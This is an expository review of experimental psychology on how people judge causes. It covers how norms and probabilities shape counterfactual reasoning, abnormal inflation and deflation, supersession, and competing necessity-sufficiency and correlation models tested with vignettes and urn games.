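When people imagine how an event could have gone differently, they change exceptions more easily than routines. They also change actions more easily than failures to act, and the main character's actions more easily than a background character's. The last two differences have little to do with how normal the behavior is, so we can't infer what people find normal just from the alternatives they imagine.

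### Wrong acts and relevant alternatives

Mr. Jones departs from his own routine but breaks no rule. Phillips and colleagues asked whether moral judgments also affect which alternatives matter to people, and whether this could explain several effects at once. Earlier experiments had found that the morality of an act influences whether people call it a cause and whether they think the agent acted freely, acted intentionally, or brought about an outcome rather than allowing it.

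The researchers reused one published story for each of these judgments. In the causal story, Professor Smith takes a pen either against the rules or with permission. In the story about freedom, a ship's captain in a storm has to throw either his wife or her expensive cargo overboard to keep the ship from capsizing. In the third, a doctor disconnects an unconscious, dying homeless man from a respirator, either to let the man die with dignity or because the doctor resents spending time and resources on him. In the fourth, a company chairman approves a profitable program without caring that it will also either harm or help the environment.

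About 400 people took part in each of the first three experiments. They read a conversation in which Sam suggests that the agent could have acted otherwise and Alex replies that this possibility isn't the relevant one to consider. The researchers scored the alternative as more relevant the less people agreed with Alex. On a scale from 1 to 7, the possibility that Professor Smith might not have taken a pen averaged 5.08 when he broke a rule and 3.42 when he had permission. For the captain, the averages were 5.72 in the version with the wife and 3.43 in the version with the cargo. The averages for the doctor's two motives differed less (5.30 and 4.58), perhaps because he does the same thing in both versions.

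In each case, a statistical analysis was consistent with wrongness making the alternative more relevant, which in turn changes the other judgment. But the data also fitted the reverse order, in which people first decide that the professor caused the problem and then find it relevant that he might have acted differently. So the researchers used the neutral version of each story and asked some participants to write about what else the agent could have done, while others only summarized the story.

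| Average agreement, from 1 to 7 | Wrong act | Neutral act | Neutral act, after writing about alternatives | Neutral act, after summarizing the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The professor caused the problem | 4.82 | 2.39 | 3.04 | 2.34 |
| The captain was forced to do it | 2.54 | 5.56 | 5.46 | 6.17 |
| The doctor ended the man's life, rather than allowing it to end | 4.54 | 3.01 | 3.46 | 2.90 |

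Writing about alternatives moved all three judgments in the same direction as wrongness did, and Phillips and colleagues report the same for intention. But the effects were much smaller, from about a quarter to a little over a third of the effect of the moral difference. People who had thought about what else the professor could have done still disagreed, on average, that he caused the problem. The researchers had expected the writing exercise to have a weaker effect because it makes an alternative relevant only indirectly. The exercise may also have worked partly by suggestion, because asking what else someone could have done can sound like criticism of what he did.

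The researchers concluded from a final experiment that what matters is whether people regard an alternative as relevant, not whether they merely consider it. Their account therefore differs from older work on mental undoing, which was about what comes to mind.

### The average and the ideal

If people had a single notion of what is normal that covered both rules and routines, breaking either would naturally have similar effects. Bear and Knobe, in *Normality*, looked for such a notion in the way people use the word. They asked 92 people about 20 quantities, such as hours of television watched per day. A third of the participants estimated the average, a third gave the ideal and a third said what was normal. For television, the mean answers were about four hours for the average, two and a half for the ideal and three for the normal amount. By these figures, people think it is normal to watch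 less television than they estimate people watch on average.

The normal amount fell between the average and the ideal for 14 of the 20 quantities, compared with about a third expected by chance. Both the average and the ideal helped predict what people called normal, but the average had roughly twice the weight. Bear and Knobe chose quantities for which they expected the average and the ideal to differ, so this result doesn't show how often the two differ in everyday life.

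The word "normal" might just be ambiguous, so they also looked at judgments that don't use it. They found the same mixture in judgments about whether an amount is large and about how good an example of its category something is. In another study, people learned about an invented object called a stagnar. Gulf News' *Caught in the normalisation trap* reports that the participants' idea of a normal stagnar soon lay between the average and the ideal.

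This is good evidence for the single sense of normality that Hitchcock and Knobe proposed, at least for quantities. It doesn't show that people use the same blend of the average and the ideal when they judge causes. In the studies of pens and parking, doing something unusual sometimes made a man seem more of a cause and sometimes less, which a fixed blend would not predict.

### What stays the same in an imagined world

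People who agree on which alternative to consider still have to work out what else would have been different. Under Pearl's procedure, we infer the background variables from what actually happened and then intervene, as in the forest fire model. The background and the causes of whatever we change must stay as they actually were.

Lucas and Kemp (2012), in *A unified theory of counterfactual reasoning*, use three radio transponders to illustrate the trouble. A is active about half the time and tends to activate B, which tends to activate C. Today all three are active. Under Pearl's procedure, A would still have been active if B had not been, since changing B can't affect A. But it is also natural to think that if B had been inactive, it would probably have been because A was inactive too. Philosophers call this reasoning from an effect to its causes backtracking.

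Lucas and Kemp allow for both answers by letting the background change. Their model works as follows:

1. Infer the background variables from what actually happened. Here they determine whether A switches on and whether conditions let each signal through.
2. Give each background variable a value in the imagined world. With probability *s*, it keeps its actual value. Otherwise, draw a new value according to how often the variable takes each value in general.
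3. Add the supposition. If someone disabled B, set B to inactive and cut it off from its causes. If B was simply found to be inactive, leave the connections in place and keep only the imagined worlds in which B is inactive.
4. Work out how likely the event in question is in the worlds that remain.

The second step makes the probability that a background variable U has the value *u* in the imagined world

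P(U′ = *u*) = *s* × [1 if *u* is the actual value, otherwise 0] + (1 − *s*) × P(U = *u*).

When *s* is 1, nothing in the background changes and the model reduces to Pearl's. When *s* is 0, the imagined world does not depend on the actual one. A value of 0.77 best fitted a set of experiments by the psychologist Lance Rips.

Suppose A is active half the time, its signal gets through to B 80% of the time, and nothing else activates B. Since both were active today, the model puts the probability that A is active in the imagined world at 0.77 + 0.23 × 0.5 = 0.885. Disabling B does not change this probability, so A would very probably still have been active.

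Now suppose someone simply observes that B is inactive. The signal gets through with probability 0.77 + 0.23 × 0.8 = 0.954, so the chance that A is active but its signal fails is 0.885 × 0.046, or about 0.041. The chance that A is inactive is 0.115. A is therefore active in only 0.041 / (0.041 + 0.115), or about 26%, of the worlds in which B is inactive.

### Reasoning from effects to causes

People do make this distinction. In experiments by Steven Sloman and David Lagnado that Lucas and Kemp reanalyzed, participants learned that one component of a rocket ship moved another and that both were moving. They tended to say that the first would still be moving if something had prevented the second from moving. They were less likely to say this when they supposed instead that someone had observed the second not moving. The wording made little difference when they reasoned forward from cause to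 effect. So people can hold the causes fixed, as in the example of the barn and its sprinklers, but they don't always do so.

Rips's experiments show more directly that these answers depend on what usually happens. In one experiment, components L and H could make a third component, C, operate. L ran 5% of the time and H ran 95% of the time, but on this occasion all three were running. Participants were asked whether L and H would each have been running if C had not been. When either component alone was certain to make C run, most people correctly inferred that neither would have been running. In the other arrangements, they tended to say that H, the component that usually runs, would still have been running. People were more willing to imagine the rare cause absent than the common one, much as they changed Mr. Jones's route when it was unusual.

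Pearl's procedure gives "yes" to all of these questions. The predictions of Lucas and Kemp's model correlated at 0.87 with people's answers across Rips's four experiments, about the same as those of a rival model that Rips favored. This is less impressive than it looks, because Lucas and Kemp chose *s* to fit the same data. Setting *s* to 0, which makes the model ignore the actual world, still gave a correlation of 0.79. But that version does badly on Sloman and Lagnado's questions about interventions, where people's answers clearly take into account that the first component was moving. Lucas and Kemp also acknowledge that they don't yet know when people take a plain "if B had not happened" as an intervention and when as an observation.

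When people imagine that an effect hadn't happened, the cause they imagine away depends partly on how well its absence would explain the change, as well as on its rarity. Dehghani and colleagues told students that three balls had all moved, and that ball C moves 90% of the time when ball A does but only 10% of the time when ball B does. The students rated from 0 to 10 how likely A and B were each to have moved if C had not. The average was 3.36 for A and 6.13 for B, so students were more inclined to imagine away the movement of A, which would better explain why C stayed still. In another experiment, people seemed readier to imagine reversing an action than a failure to act, and readier to imagine changing the main character's behavior than an opponent's. However, the test statistics in the paper are too small for the significance levels it reports for these two results.

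### Can a broken rule make a counterfactual true?

These experiments show that statistical norms can change which counterfactuals people accept, mostly when people reason backward from an effect. The experiments do not show this for moral rules, because Sloman and Lagnado, Rips, and Dehghani and colleagues did not vary whether an act was wrong. Phillips and colleagues did, but they asked whether an alternative was relevant, not what would have happened if it had occurred.

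When an outcome needs two events, the counterfactuals people accept also seem unable to explain why they prefer abnormal causes. If we intervene to stop either man from taking a pen, the receptionist has one left, whatever the other man does. In Lucas and Kemp's model, both counterfactuals are therefore certain, however unusual or forbidden either act was. If people still call only the professor the cause, something else must explain the difference, perhaps the relevance of the alternatives.

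Norms could make more difference when either of two events is enough to cause an outcome. Suppose lightning strikes a dry forest just as someone drops a match. Pearl's procedure keeps the match in place, so the forest would definitely have burned without the lightning. In Lucas and Kemp's model, the match stays in place with probability 0.77 and is otherwise redrawn at its usual rate. If people drop matches there on 5% of occasions, the probability of a fire without the lightning is 0.77 + 0.23 × 0.05, or about 0.78. If they do so on 95% of occasions, it is about 0.99. A rule against dropping matches could also lower this probability if it led people to expect fewer matches, but the effect would then depend on a belief about what usually happens. Psychologists have since based measures of causal strength on imagined worlds of this kind.

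### Changing one event and calling another the cause

One objection to all these accounts is that people often imagine changing one event while calling another the cause. *Counterfactual Thought* (Byrne, 2016) describes how David Mandel and Darrin Lehman found this pattern using a version of the Mr. Jones story. A drunk driver swerves across the road and hits Mr. Jones, who is driving home by an unusual route. People say the drunk driver caused the accident, but their "if only" thoughts are about Mr. Jones taking his usual route.

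Byrne suggests that causal explanations and counterfactual thoughts serve different purposes. When people explain an outcome, they usually name a strong cause that tends to occur with it, as drunk driving does with accidents. When they imagine an alternative, they look for a way the outcome could have been prevented, which may mean removing something that only made it possible. But she thinks the two are related. In another study, people judged that a painkiller had caused a runner's fatigue when an alternative drug would not have tired her, and they gave the painkiller a smaller causal role when the alternative would have tired her too.

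The drunk driver case is a serious problem for the view that people select as the cause whatever they most readily imagine being different. It is less of a problem for the view that they select the cause whose alternative seems most relevant. Mr. Jones only departed from a habit, while the driver broke an important rule. People may think of the route first because the story is about Mr. Jones, as the focus rule predicts, and still consider it more relevant that the driver could have stayed sober. Mandel and Lehman's result is compatible with this explanation but doesn't establish it.

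Gerstenberg (2024) gives a different reply in *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition*, which is that people use more than one counterfactual when they judge a cause. He describes experiments with animated balls. In 18 clips, ball A hits ball B, and B either goes through a gate or misses it. One group judged whether A had caused or prevented the outcome, and another judged whether the outcome would have been different without A. The two groups' average answers correlated at 0.96. Some pairs of clips showed exactly the same collision, but the outcome would have been different without A in only one clip of the pair. People's causal judgments also differed between the two clips, so they can't have depended only on what actually happened.

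Eye movements suggest that people simulate these alternatives without being told to. When participants expected a causal question, about a quarter of their rapid eye movements before the collision landed near the path B would have taken without A, compared with 8% when they expected a question about where B ended up.

With three balls, people's ratings of responsibility can differ from their judgments of what would have happened. In one clip, A hits B, which then knocks a third ball, E, through the gate. People gave B a fairly high responsibility rating, although they thought E would have gone in without B. In another, B knocks A out of E's way without touching E. People gave B a low rating, although they thought E would have missed without it. Gerstenberg's explanation is that people care whether a ball affected how the outcome came about, as well as whether it came about at all. A small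 change to B's path in the first clip would have changed exactly how E went in, but B had no such influence in the second. The account still has trouble explaining preemption, where people give the maximum rating to a ball that made no difference to whether the outcome occurred.

This reply works well for the balls but only partly for Mr. Jones. In the animations, the experimenters decide which ball people should imagine away, while Mandel and Lehman's participants chose what to change. Gerstenberg says that what determines this choice is an open question. It is harder to answer for a person than for a ball, because one can imagine the driver absent, sober, or replaced by someone else. Courts sometimes ask what a reasonable person would have done in the defendant's place, and then a norm determines the alternative.

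## Why does the same norm violation raise causal ratings in some situations and lower them in others?

In the pen vignette, the shortage depended on both men, and people rated the professor as more of a cause because he broke a rule. This effect, called abnormal inflation, occurs when an outcome needs both events. When either event alone would have been enough, people rate an event as less of a cause if it breaks a norm. Their ratings of one event also depend on whether the other was normal. A simple preference for abnormal causes can't produce all of these patterns.

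### When someone else breaks the rule

In *Carter v. Towne* (1870), a court had to decide whether a man who sold gunpowder to a child had caused the child's injuries. The child's mother and aunt had hidden the powder where they knew the child could get it. The court held that the seller was not the cause because the mother and aunt had been negligent. *Causal Superseding* (Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues, 2015) investigated whether ordinary people also rate one person as less of a cause when someone else has done wrong. Later researchers call this effect supersession.

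In the first experiment, Sue buys the left half of a pair of bookends, and her husband Bill either buys the right half from a friend or steals it. Sixty people rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Sue had caused the couple to own the pair. Her average rating was 4.40 when Bill bought his bookend and 3.37 when he stole it, though she did the same thing in both versions.

Participants also thought it was worse for the couple to own the pair when Bill had stolen half of it, so they may have been excusing Sue for a bad outcome. To test this, the researchers adapted the story about the central computer from Reuter and colleagues. In one version, two people logging in at once deletes emails containing dangerous viruses, which participants considered a very good result. Suzy's average rating was still lower when Billy had logged in against the rules (2.90) than when he was allowed to (4.27),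 even though there was no bad outcome to excuse her for.

The next two experiments compared conjunctive structures, where both events are necessary for the outcome, with disjunctive ones, where either is enough. In the first, which analyzed responses from 234 people, Suzy's boss tells her to come in at nine. Depending on the version, he tells Billy to do the same or to stay away. Both arrive at nine and a motion detector goes off. In some versions the detector responds only to more than one person, and in others it responds to anyone.

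In the other experiment, with 107 people in the analysis, Alex flips a coin and rolls two dice. To win, he needs both heads and a high enough total on the dice, while in the disjunctive version he needs only one of these. Depending on the condition, the total has to be higher than 2, which is very likely, or higher than 11, which is very unlikely. In every condition, he gets heads and rolls a 12.

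| Average agreement, from 1 to 7 | Other event normal | Other event abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Suzy set off the detector (needs two people) | 4.11 | 2.46 |
| Suzy set off the detector (one is enough) | 4.62 | 4.53 |
| Alex won because of the coin (needs both) | 5.19 | 2.88 |
| Alex won because of the coin (either is enough) | 4.27 | 4.46 |

Supersession was large in both conjunctive versions and absent in both disjunctive ones. Its size depended little on whether the other event broke a rule or was merely improbable.

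Kominsky and colleagues propose that an event's causal rating depends on whether it would still have been sufficient for the outcome if the circumstances had been a little different. When Billy is supposed to stay away, people readily imagine him doing so. Suzy's arrival would then have had no effect if the detector needs two people, but would still have set it off if one is enough. This explains why Suzy's rating depends on Billy's behavior only in the conjunctive version. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't explain why Billy himself seems more of a cause when he breaks a rule.

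### When breaking a rule makes someone less of a cause

Participants in the motion detector experiment were asked only about Suzy. In *Normality and actual causal strength*, Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) used the same story to ask about Billy and added three new stories, including one in which he might ignore a signal and help cause a bridge to collapse. Their second experiment used four stories about improbable events instead of broken rules. After excluding people who failed comprehension questions, the researchers had answers from 426 people in the first experiment and 370 in the second.

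| Average agreement that the event was the cause, from 1 to 7 | Event normal | Event abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, outcome needs both events | 3.37 | 5.61 |
| Rules, either event is enough | 4.18 | 3.25 |
| Probability, outcome needs both events | 4.58 | 5.58 |
| Probability, either event is enough | 4.67 | 3.89 |

In the conjunctive versions, people rated the abnormal event as more of a cause, which is the familiar abnormal inflation. In the disjunctive versions, they rated it as less of a cause, an effect the researchers call abnormal deflation. The researchers had predicted this deflation from a formal model before running the experiments.

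Inflation was more than twice as large for broken rules as for improbable events, but deflation was about the same for both. Among the stories about rules, inflation was smallest in the one with a good outcome, where a stolen battery helps to start a car. Icard and colleagues suggest that people may also be reluctant to give a wrongdoer credit for something good.

When Billy broke the rule in the disjunctive version, his rating went down but Suzy's stayed the same. If people had a fixed amount of causation to divide between the two, hers should have gone up.

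### Imagining the cause present or absent

The model behind the prediction combines two tests. One is a necessity test, which asks whether the outcome would have failed to happen without the event. The other is a sufficiency test, which asks whether the event would still have led to the outcome if other things had been different. Which test people apply depends on what they happen to imagine. To judge whether C caused E when another event A also occurred, a person repeats the following steps:

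1. Imagine C happening, with probability P(C), or not happening, with probability 1 − P(C).
2. If C doesn't happen, keep A as it actually was and check whether E fails to happen. This is the necessity test.
3. If C happens, imagine A afresh, so that it happens with probability P(A), and check whether E happens. This is the sufficiency test.
4. After enough repetitions, take the proportion of checks that succeeded as C's causal strength.

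In the long run, this proportion approaches

causal strength = (1 − P(C)) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency.

The necessity test holds the actual circumstances fixed, while the sufficiency test varies them. This asymmetry in the model comes from the philosopher James Woodward, who argued that an event can be a strong cause even if it was necessary only by luck, but not if it was sufficient only by luck.

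In a conjunctive structure, C always passes the necessity test, because E can't happen without it. It passes the sufficiency test only when A happens too. The necessity score is therefore 1 and the sufficiency score is P(A), which gives

causal strength = (1 − P(C)) × 1 + P(C) × P(A) = P(C)P(A) + 1 − P(C).

In a disjunctive structure, C never passes the necessity test, because A actually happened and was enough. C always passes the sufficiency test. The formula becomes

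causal strength = (1 − P(C)) × 0 + P(C) × 1 = P(C).

Suppose a player draws a green ball from a box where one ball in ten is green, and a blue ball from a box where nine in ten are blue. Let C be drawing the green ball and A be drawing the blue one, so P(C) = 0.1 and P(A) = 0.9. If the player needs both colors to win, the green ball's causal strength is 0.1 × 0.9 + 1 − 0.1 = 0.99. Exchanging the two probabilities gives the blue ball's strength, 0.9 × 0.1 + 1 − 0.9 = 0.19. Under the model, the green ball therefore counts as the cause of the win.

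Changing one probability at a time separates the two effects. If nine in ten balls in the first box were green, the green ball's strength would fall from 0.99 to 0.91, which is abnormal inflation in reverse. The blue ball's strength would rise from 0.19 to 0.91, because its effect would no longer depend on an unlikely draw from the first box. With these numbers, the unusual ball stands out mainly because of supersession, since its rarity lowers the blue ball's strength by 0.72 and raises its own by only 0.08.

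If either color is enough to win, the green ball's strength is 0.1 and the blue ball's is 0.9. Making green balls more common would raise the green ball's strength, which matches abnormal deflation. The formula for this case doesn't contain P(A), so there is no supersession.

Older measures of causal strength can't reproduce all of this. One standard measure subtracts the probability of the outcome without the cause from its probability with the cause. In the conjunctive game, this gives the green ball a strength of P(A), however rare green balls are, so the measure predicts supersession but not inflation. Most such measures describe how strongly one kind of event tends to produce another, so it isn't surprising that they poorly predict what people say about a single occasion.

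### Probability when the norm is a moral one

In a game with balls, P(C) can be the actual chance of drawing a green ball. The model needs a different kind of probability for moral norms. In the pen vignette, professors take pens all the time, so Professor Smith is likely to take one, but people still treat his act as abnormal.

Icard and colleagues use what they call a sampling propensity, the chance that someone thinking about a situation will imagine a particular event. This may differ from how likely she believes the event to be. Icard and Knobe (2016), in *Causality, Normality, and Sampling Propensity*, give the example of police who ought to respect certain rights of defendants but almost never do. When the police ignore a defendant's rights, an observer may well imagine them respecting those rights because that is what they should have done, even though she doesn't think it was likely.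 In the same way, someone watching another person struggle with a puzzle tends to think of good moves, even if the other person was unlikely to make them.

Setting P(C) to 0.1 for a forbidden act therefore means that people imagine the act happening in only one in ten of the alternatives they consider. This probability doesn't measure how often people actually do it. If Professor Smith's act has a low probability in this sense, people mostly imagine him leaving the pens alone, and then test whether his taking one was necessary for the shortage.

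Some independent evidence supports this assumption. When people suggest how a story could have gone differently, they are more likely to mention alternatives that are common or morally good. Phillips and colleagues found that people also consider it more relevant that someone might have acted otherwise if he did something wrong. But these findings concern what people mention or find relevant, and don't show that people repeatedly sample alternatives when they judge causes. Icard and colleagues didn't test this, and note that their formulas would still work if P(C) were just a measure of how normal an event is.

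The larger difficulty is that researchers can't count sampling propensities the way they can count balls in a box. For moral norms, the model predicts which ratings will rise and which will fall, but it needs further assumptions to predict by how much. It also doesn't specify how people combine what usually happens with what ought to happen.

### When both people break a rule

The model also predicts that supersession in conjunctive structures should be weaker when C is itself abnormal. Equivalently, breaking a norm should raise C's rating more when A also breaks one. This is because A's normality affects C's causal strength only through the sufficiency test, which people apply less often when C is abnormal.

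Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2022) tested this in *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*, using five stories about Sam and Brook. In one story, each man takes one of the last two copies of a new book from a library, so another reader finds none left. Each either checks his copy out or slips it into his bag because he owes late fees. Participants rated how much Sam caused the library to run out.

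Among the 1,000 people who read the stories, breaking a rule raised Sam's rating by 2.30 points when Brook had behaved properly and by 2.75 when Brook had also broken a rule. The second experiment, with 3,000 participants, replaced wrongdoing with malfunctions in the wires of a machine or the organs of an alien. A malfunction raised a part's rating by 0.98 when the other part was working properly and by 1.55 when it wasn't.

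This is good evidence for the model, because its formula predicts the effect even though it was designed without the effect in mind. It gives another reason to reject the idea that causes share a fixed amount of causation. If Sam's causal rating could rise only as Brook's fell, Sam's wrongdoing should lower Brook's rating more when Brook has also done wrong, but the results imply that it lowers Brook's rating less.

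However, the effect is much smaller than the model could produce. In the conjunctive formula, inflation is proportional to 1 − P(A). If people imagined a permitted act with probability 0.9 and a forbidden one with probability 0.1, inflation would be nine times as large when the other person broke a rule. In the experiments, it was about 1.2 times as large for moral rules and 1.6 times as large for malfunctions. The formula can fit these results if norms change what people imagine much less than those probabilities suggest, but the experiments didn't measure how much norms change what people imagine.

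### Correlation across imagined worlds

*Counterfactuals and the logic of causal selection* defends a different measure, which Quillien had introduced earlier. Quillien and Lucas propose that people imagine many ways the situation could have gone and judge C to be a cause of E to the extent that C and E vary together across these possibilities. In simple cases like the game with two boxes, this measure is the correlation between C and E.

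Take 100 imagined rounds of the game in which the player needs both colors. On average, he draws green in 10 rounds and blue in 90, and he wins in 9. He has a green ball in every round he wins and in only one round he loses, so drawing green and winning are highly correlated. He also has a blue ball in every round he wins, but he has one in 81 rounds he loses as well, so drawing blue tells us much less about whether he wins. For two independent events, the correlation in a conjunctive structure is

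√[P(A)(1 − P(C)) / (1 − P(A)P(C))],

which is 0.94 for the green ball and 0.10 for the blue one.

If either color is enough, the player wins 91 rounds out of 100. He has a blue ball in 90 of them and in none of the 9 he loses, so now the blue ball is highly correlated with winning. The formula for a disjunctive structure is

√[P(C)(1 − P(A)) / (P(A) + P(C) − P(A)P(C))],

which gives 0.10 for the green ball and 0.94 for the blue one.

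| Causal strength, with P(green) = 0.1 and P(blue) = 0.9 | Necessity and sufficiency | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Green ball, player needs both | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Blue ball, player needs both | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Green ball, either is enough | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Blue ball, either is enough | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The two measures give almost the same results in this example, but for quite different reasons. In the conjunctive game, the green ball counts as a strong cause on the first measure because people mostly imagine it absent and find that it was necessary. It counts as a strong cause on the correlation measure because getting a green ball is the hard part of winning.

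Quillien and Lucas also assume that people imagine worlds close to what actually happened. They take this assumption from Lucas and Kemp's model, in which each background variable keeps its actual value with probability *s* and otherwise takes a new one at random. Their experiments are best fit by *s* = 0.73. Someone who has just seen the player draw a green ball then imagines him drawing it again with probability 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.1 = 0.757, and drawing the blue ball again with probability 0.973. The correlations are 0.95 for green and 0.28 for blue in the conjunctive game, and 0.14 and 0.49 in the disjunctive game, which is the same order as before.

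Quillien and Lucas use the correlation measure to explain how people decide which causes of an outcome mattered most. They assume that people have already excluded events that weren't causes, since the measure isn't meant to do this. For example, if two people throw stones at a bottle and the second stone arrives after the first has broken it, throwing the second stone is still correlated with the bottle breaking across imagined worlds.

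### Graded ratings

Researchers can't tell the measures apart just by comparing normal and abnormal events. In *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2019) used a game like the one above and varied the chance of drawing each color from 10% to 100%. Participants rated how much drawing the green ball had caused a player to win.

When Joe needed both colors, people rated the green ball higher the less likely it was (inflation) and the more likely the blue ball was (supersession). When either color was enough, they rated the green ball higher the more likely it was (deflation), and also tended to rate it higher when the blue ball was less likely. The correlation measure predicts this last effect. With P(C) at 0.1, reducing P(A) from 0.9 to 0.1 raises the green ball's strength from 0.10 to 0.69, while the necessity-sufficiency measure leaves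 it at 0.10. But the effect in people's ratings was weak and came mostly from cases where the blue ball was certain, which may be why Kominsky and colleagues didn't find it in their smaller experiments.

These ratings don't clearly favor either measure. The correlation measure fits them better in the conjunctive game, but the necessity-sufficiency measure does at least as well in the disjunctive one. Quillien and Lucas reanalyzed nine studies, including those by Morris and colleagues, and found that both measures fit well, as did a version of the correlation measure in which people ignore what actually happened.

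The interaction found by Gill and colleagues doesn't settle the question either. They looked for it in the ratings of Joe's game and found no sign of it, even at the probabilities for which the necessity-sufficiency measure predicts it most strongly. The interaction may occur only with rules and malfunctions, or people may treat explicit numbers as a mathematical puzzle.

Whether the correlation measure predicts the interaction depends on how often people imagine each event. If they imagine normal events with probability 0.9 and abnormal ones with probability 0.1, the measure wrongly predicts slightly less inflation when the other event is abnormal (0.20) than when it is normal (0.26). If imagined worlds stay close to the actual one, with *s* at 0.73, it predicts more inflation when the other event is abnormal (0.38 compared with 0.25). That agrees with the results for rules, but the measure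 then wrongly predicts the same effect in Joe's game.

### Games with three or four urns

Quillien and Lucas designed new games for which the measures make different predictions. In the first, a player draws one ball from each of four urns and needs at least three colored balls to win. In two of the urns, one ball in ten is colored, and in the other two, nine in ten are. The player draws a colored ball from all four. No single draw was necessary because any three would have been enough, so the necessity-sufficiency measure predicts that people will favor the likely draws. The unlikely draws are more highly correlated with winning, so the correlation measure predicts the opposite. The 37 participants gave the unlikely draws an average causal rating of 6.45 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 5.35 for the likely ones.

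The next game had three urns, with a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of a colored ball, and the player needed at least two colored balls to win. When he drew one from every urn, participants gave the 50% urn the highest causal rating, 6.52, compared with 5.52 for the 5% urn and 5.12 for the 95% urn. In many of the imagined rounds, he draws a colored ball from the 95% urn but not from the 5% urn, so whether he wins depends on the 50% urn. A simple preference for rare causes or for common ones would not explain why the 50% urn was rated highest.

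Quillien and Lucas then changed only the balls the player drew. This time he drew a black ball from the 95% urn and colored balls from the other two, so he still won. People now rated the 5% urn higher than the 50% urn (7.65 versus 6.36). If imagined worlds stay close to the actual one, the player often misses at the 95% urn in those worlds too. He then needs colored balls from both other urns, and the 5% urn becomes the main obstacle. Participants played the same practice rounds in both versions, so they can't have relied only on what they had learned about how often each draw leads to a win.

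Across the five average ratings from these two versions, the predictions of the correlation measure correlated at 0.99 with people's answers, compared with 0.67 for the necessity-sufficiency measure and only 0.25 for the correlation measure without the pull towards the actual world. The reversal between the two versions is stronger evidence than the high correlation, because there are only five averages and Quillien and Lucas chose *s* partly to fit them.

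These results count against the necessity-sufficiency measure in the form Quillien and Lucas tested, which treats an event as either necessary or not. Icard and colleagues left open how to extend the measure beyond two causes and suggested that necessity might come in degrees. A version that gave some credit to nearly necessary events might do better, but someone would have to specify exactly how to assign that credit.

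Both measures also apply to only one event at a time. *Plural Causes* proposes that people sometimes select a pair of events instead. If someone gets a stomachache whenever she eats at least two of three rich dishes, blaming two dishes together may be more natural than ranking the dishes individually.

### Preventing someone from preventing something

In all these cases, the abnormal event directly helps bring about the outcome, so perhaps its abnormality just draws attention to what it did. In *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention* (2025), O'Neill, Henne and colleagues tested a case where this explanation is less plausible. In a crowded bar, Mike knocks a bottle over. Jack is about to catch it when Peter bumps into him, and the bottle falls and spills. Philosophers call this double prevention, because Peter prevents Jack from preventing the spill.

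The spill depended on both Mike and Peter, but people usually consider Mike more of a cause. Many philosophers and psychologists have taken this as evidence that people think causes transfer force or energy, as Mike does to the bottle and Peter doesn't. Both counterfactual measures offer another explanation. Peter's act makes a difference only in worlds where Jack would otherwise have caught the bottle. If people seldom imagine such worlds, Peter will seem less of a cause.

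The researchers therefore varied how normal it would have been for Jack to catch the bottle. He was either a skilled juggler who could reach it easily or a slow man who could hardly reach it. In both versions, Peter pushed him on purpose. A third group among the 626 participants read a version in which nothing was abnormal and Peter bumped into Jack by accident.

| Average causal rating, from 0 to 1 | Mike | Peter |
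|---|---|---|
| Nothing abnormal | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Jack could easily catch the bottle | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Jack could hardly reach the bottle | 0.80 | 0.53 |

People preferred Mike in every version, but much less strongly when Jack could easily have made the catch. Jack never touched the bottle, so his ability probably matters only because people think about what he would have done. But a skilled juggler is also more likely to succeed if he tries, so the result may reflect people's confidence that the spill depended on Peter, as well as how normal Jack's attempt was.

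The second experiment used cleaner stories. In one, James always gets tired in the afternoon after a morning of paperwork. He orders a coffee after lunch, which would have kept him awake, but a bad-tempered barista secretly gives him decaf. In one version of the story James drinks coffee every day, and in the other he almost never does. Each of the 2,100 participants read one of five stories. When the thing that could have prevented the outcome (such as the coffee) was normal, people tended to rate the person who interfered with it (such as the barista) as more of a cause than the direct cause, at 0.82 versus 0.67. When it was unusual, the two ratings were almost equal, at 0.71 and 0.73.

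The evidence for this difference was only moderate, because the results varied a lot between stories. When the preventer was normal, people clearly favored the interfering person in four of the five stories. When the preventer was unusual, they favored the direct cause in one story, the interfering person in another and neither in a third. A theory based only on transfers of force can't easily explain why people ever favor the barista. But how normal the possible preventer is clearly isn't the only thing that matters.

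The models fitted the first experiment only moderately well, each accounting for about 36% of the variation in ratings. O'Neill and colleagues used the ratings to estimate how often people imagined each event. For the necessity-sufficiency measure to fit, people would have to imagine Mike's ordinary accident with a probability of only 0.40 and Peter's deliberate push with a probability of 0.60, the reverse of what one would expect if people imagine normal events more often. The correlation measure gave more plausible estimates for Jack of 0.95 when he could easily make the catch and 0.74 when he couldn't.

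### Chains and unreliable causes

In most of these games and stories, causes act directly and never fail. Rehder, Zheng and colleagues, in *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026), taught 47 students about a system of hormones in mice where causes can be indirect and can fail. Hormone A usually produces hormone B, and either B or C usually produces D. B and D also occasionally appear for other reasons. The students then learned which hormones particular mice had. They judged what would have been different if a hormone had been present or absent, and how far one hormone explained another.

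The researchers compared four models. The first combines Lucas and Kemp's account of imagined worlds with the correlation measure. Two new models replace the parameter *s* with a process in which people start from what actually happened and take a limited number of random steps away from it. One, the Exogenous Sampler, changes the background variables, and the other changes the hormones directly. The fourth model ignores what actually happened. The experiment tested whether the account of imagined worlds still works in a more complicated system. It did not involve rules or vary how normal an event was, and it did not test the necessity-sufficiency measure, because all four models use correlation to judge causes.

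Lucas and Kemp's account and the Exogenous Sampler did best and were nearly tied. Their predictions correlated at about 0.68 with an individual student's answers, compared with 0.57 for the model that ignored the actual mouse. The students differed widely in how closely their imagined worlds followed the actual one. The median *s* was 0.26, far below the 0.73 that fitted the urn games, and the model that ignored the actual mouse best fitted about a fifth of the students.

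None of the models accounted for the full range of answers. For judgments about causes, the two best models' predictions correlated at about 0.95 with the students' average ratings but at only 0.73 with individual students' ratings. The models also mispredicted some of the averages. When a mouse had all four hormones, students rated the causes of D more highly than the models predicted, especially A, which affects D only through B. The models also overestimated how far students would think the absence of C explained the absence of D in a mouse that had B but neither A nor C.

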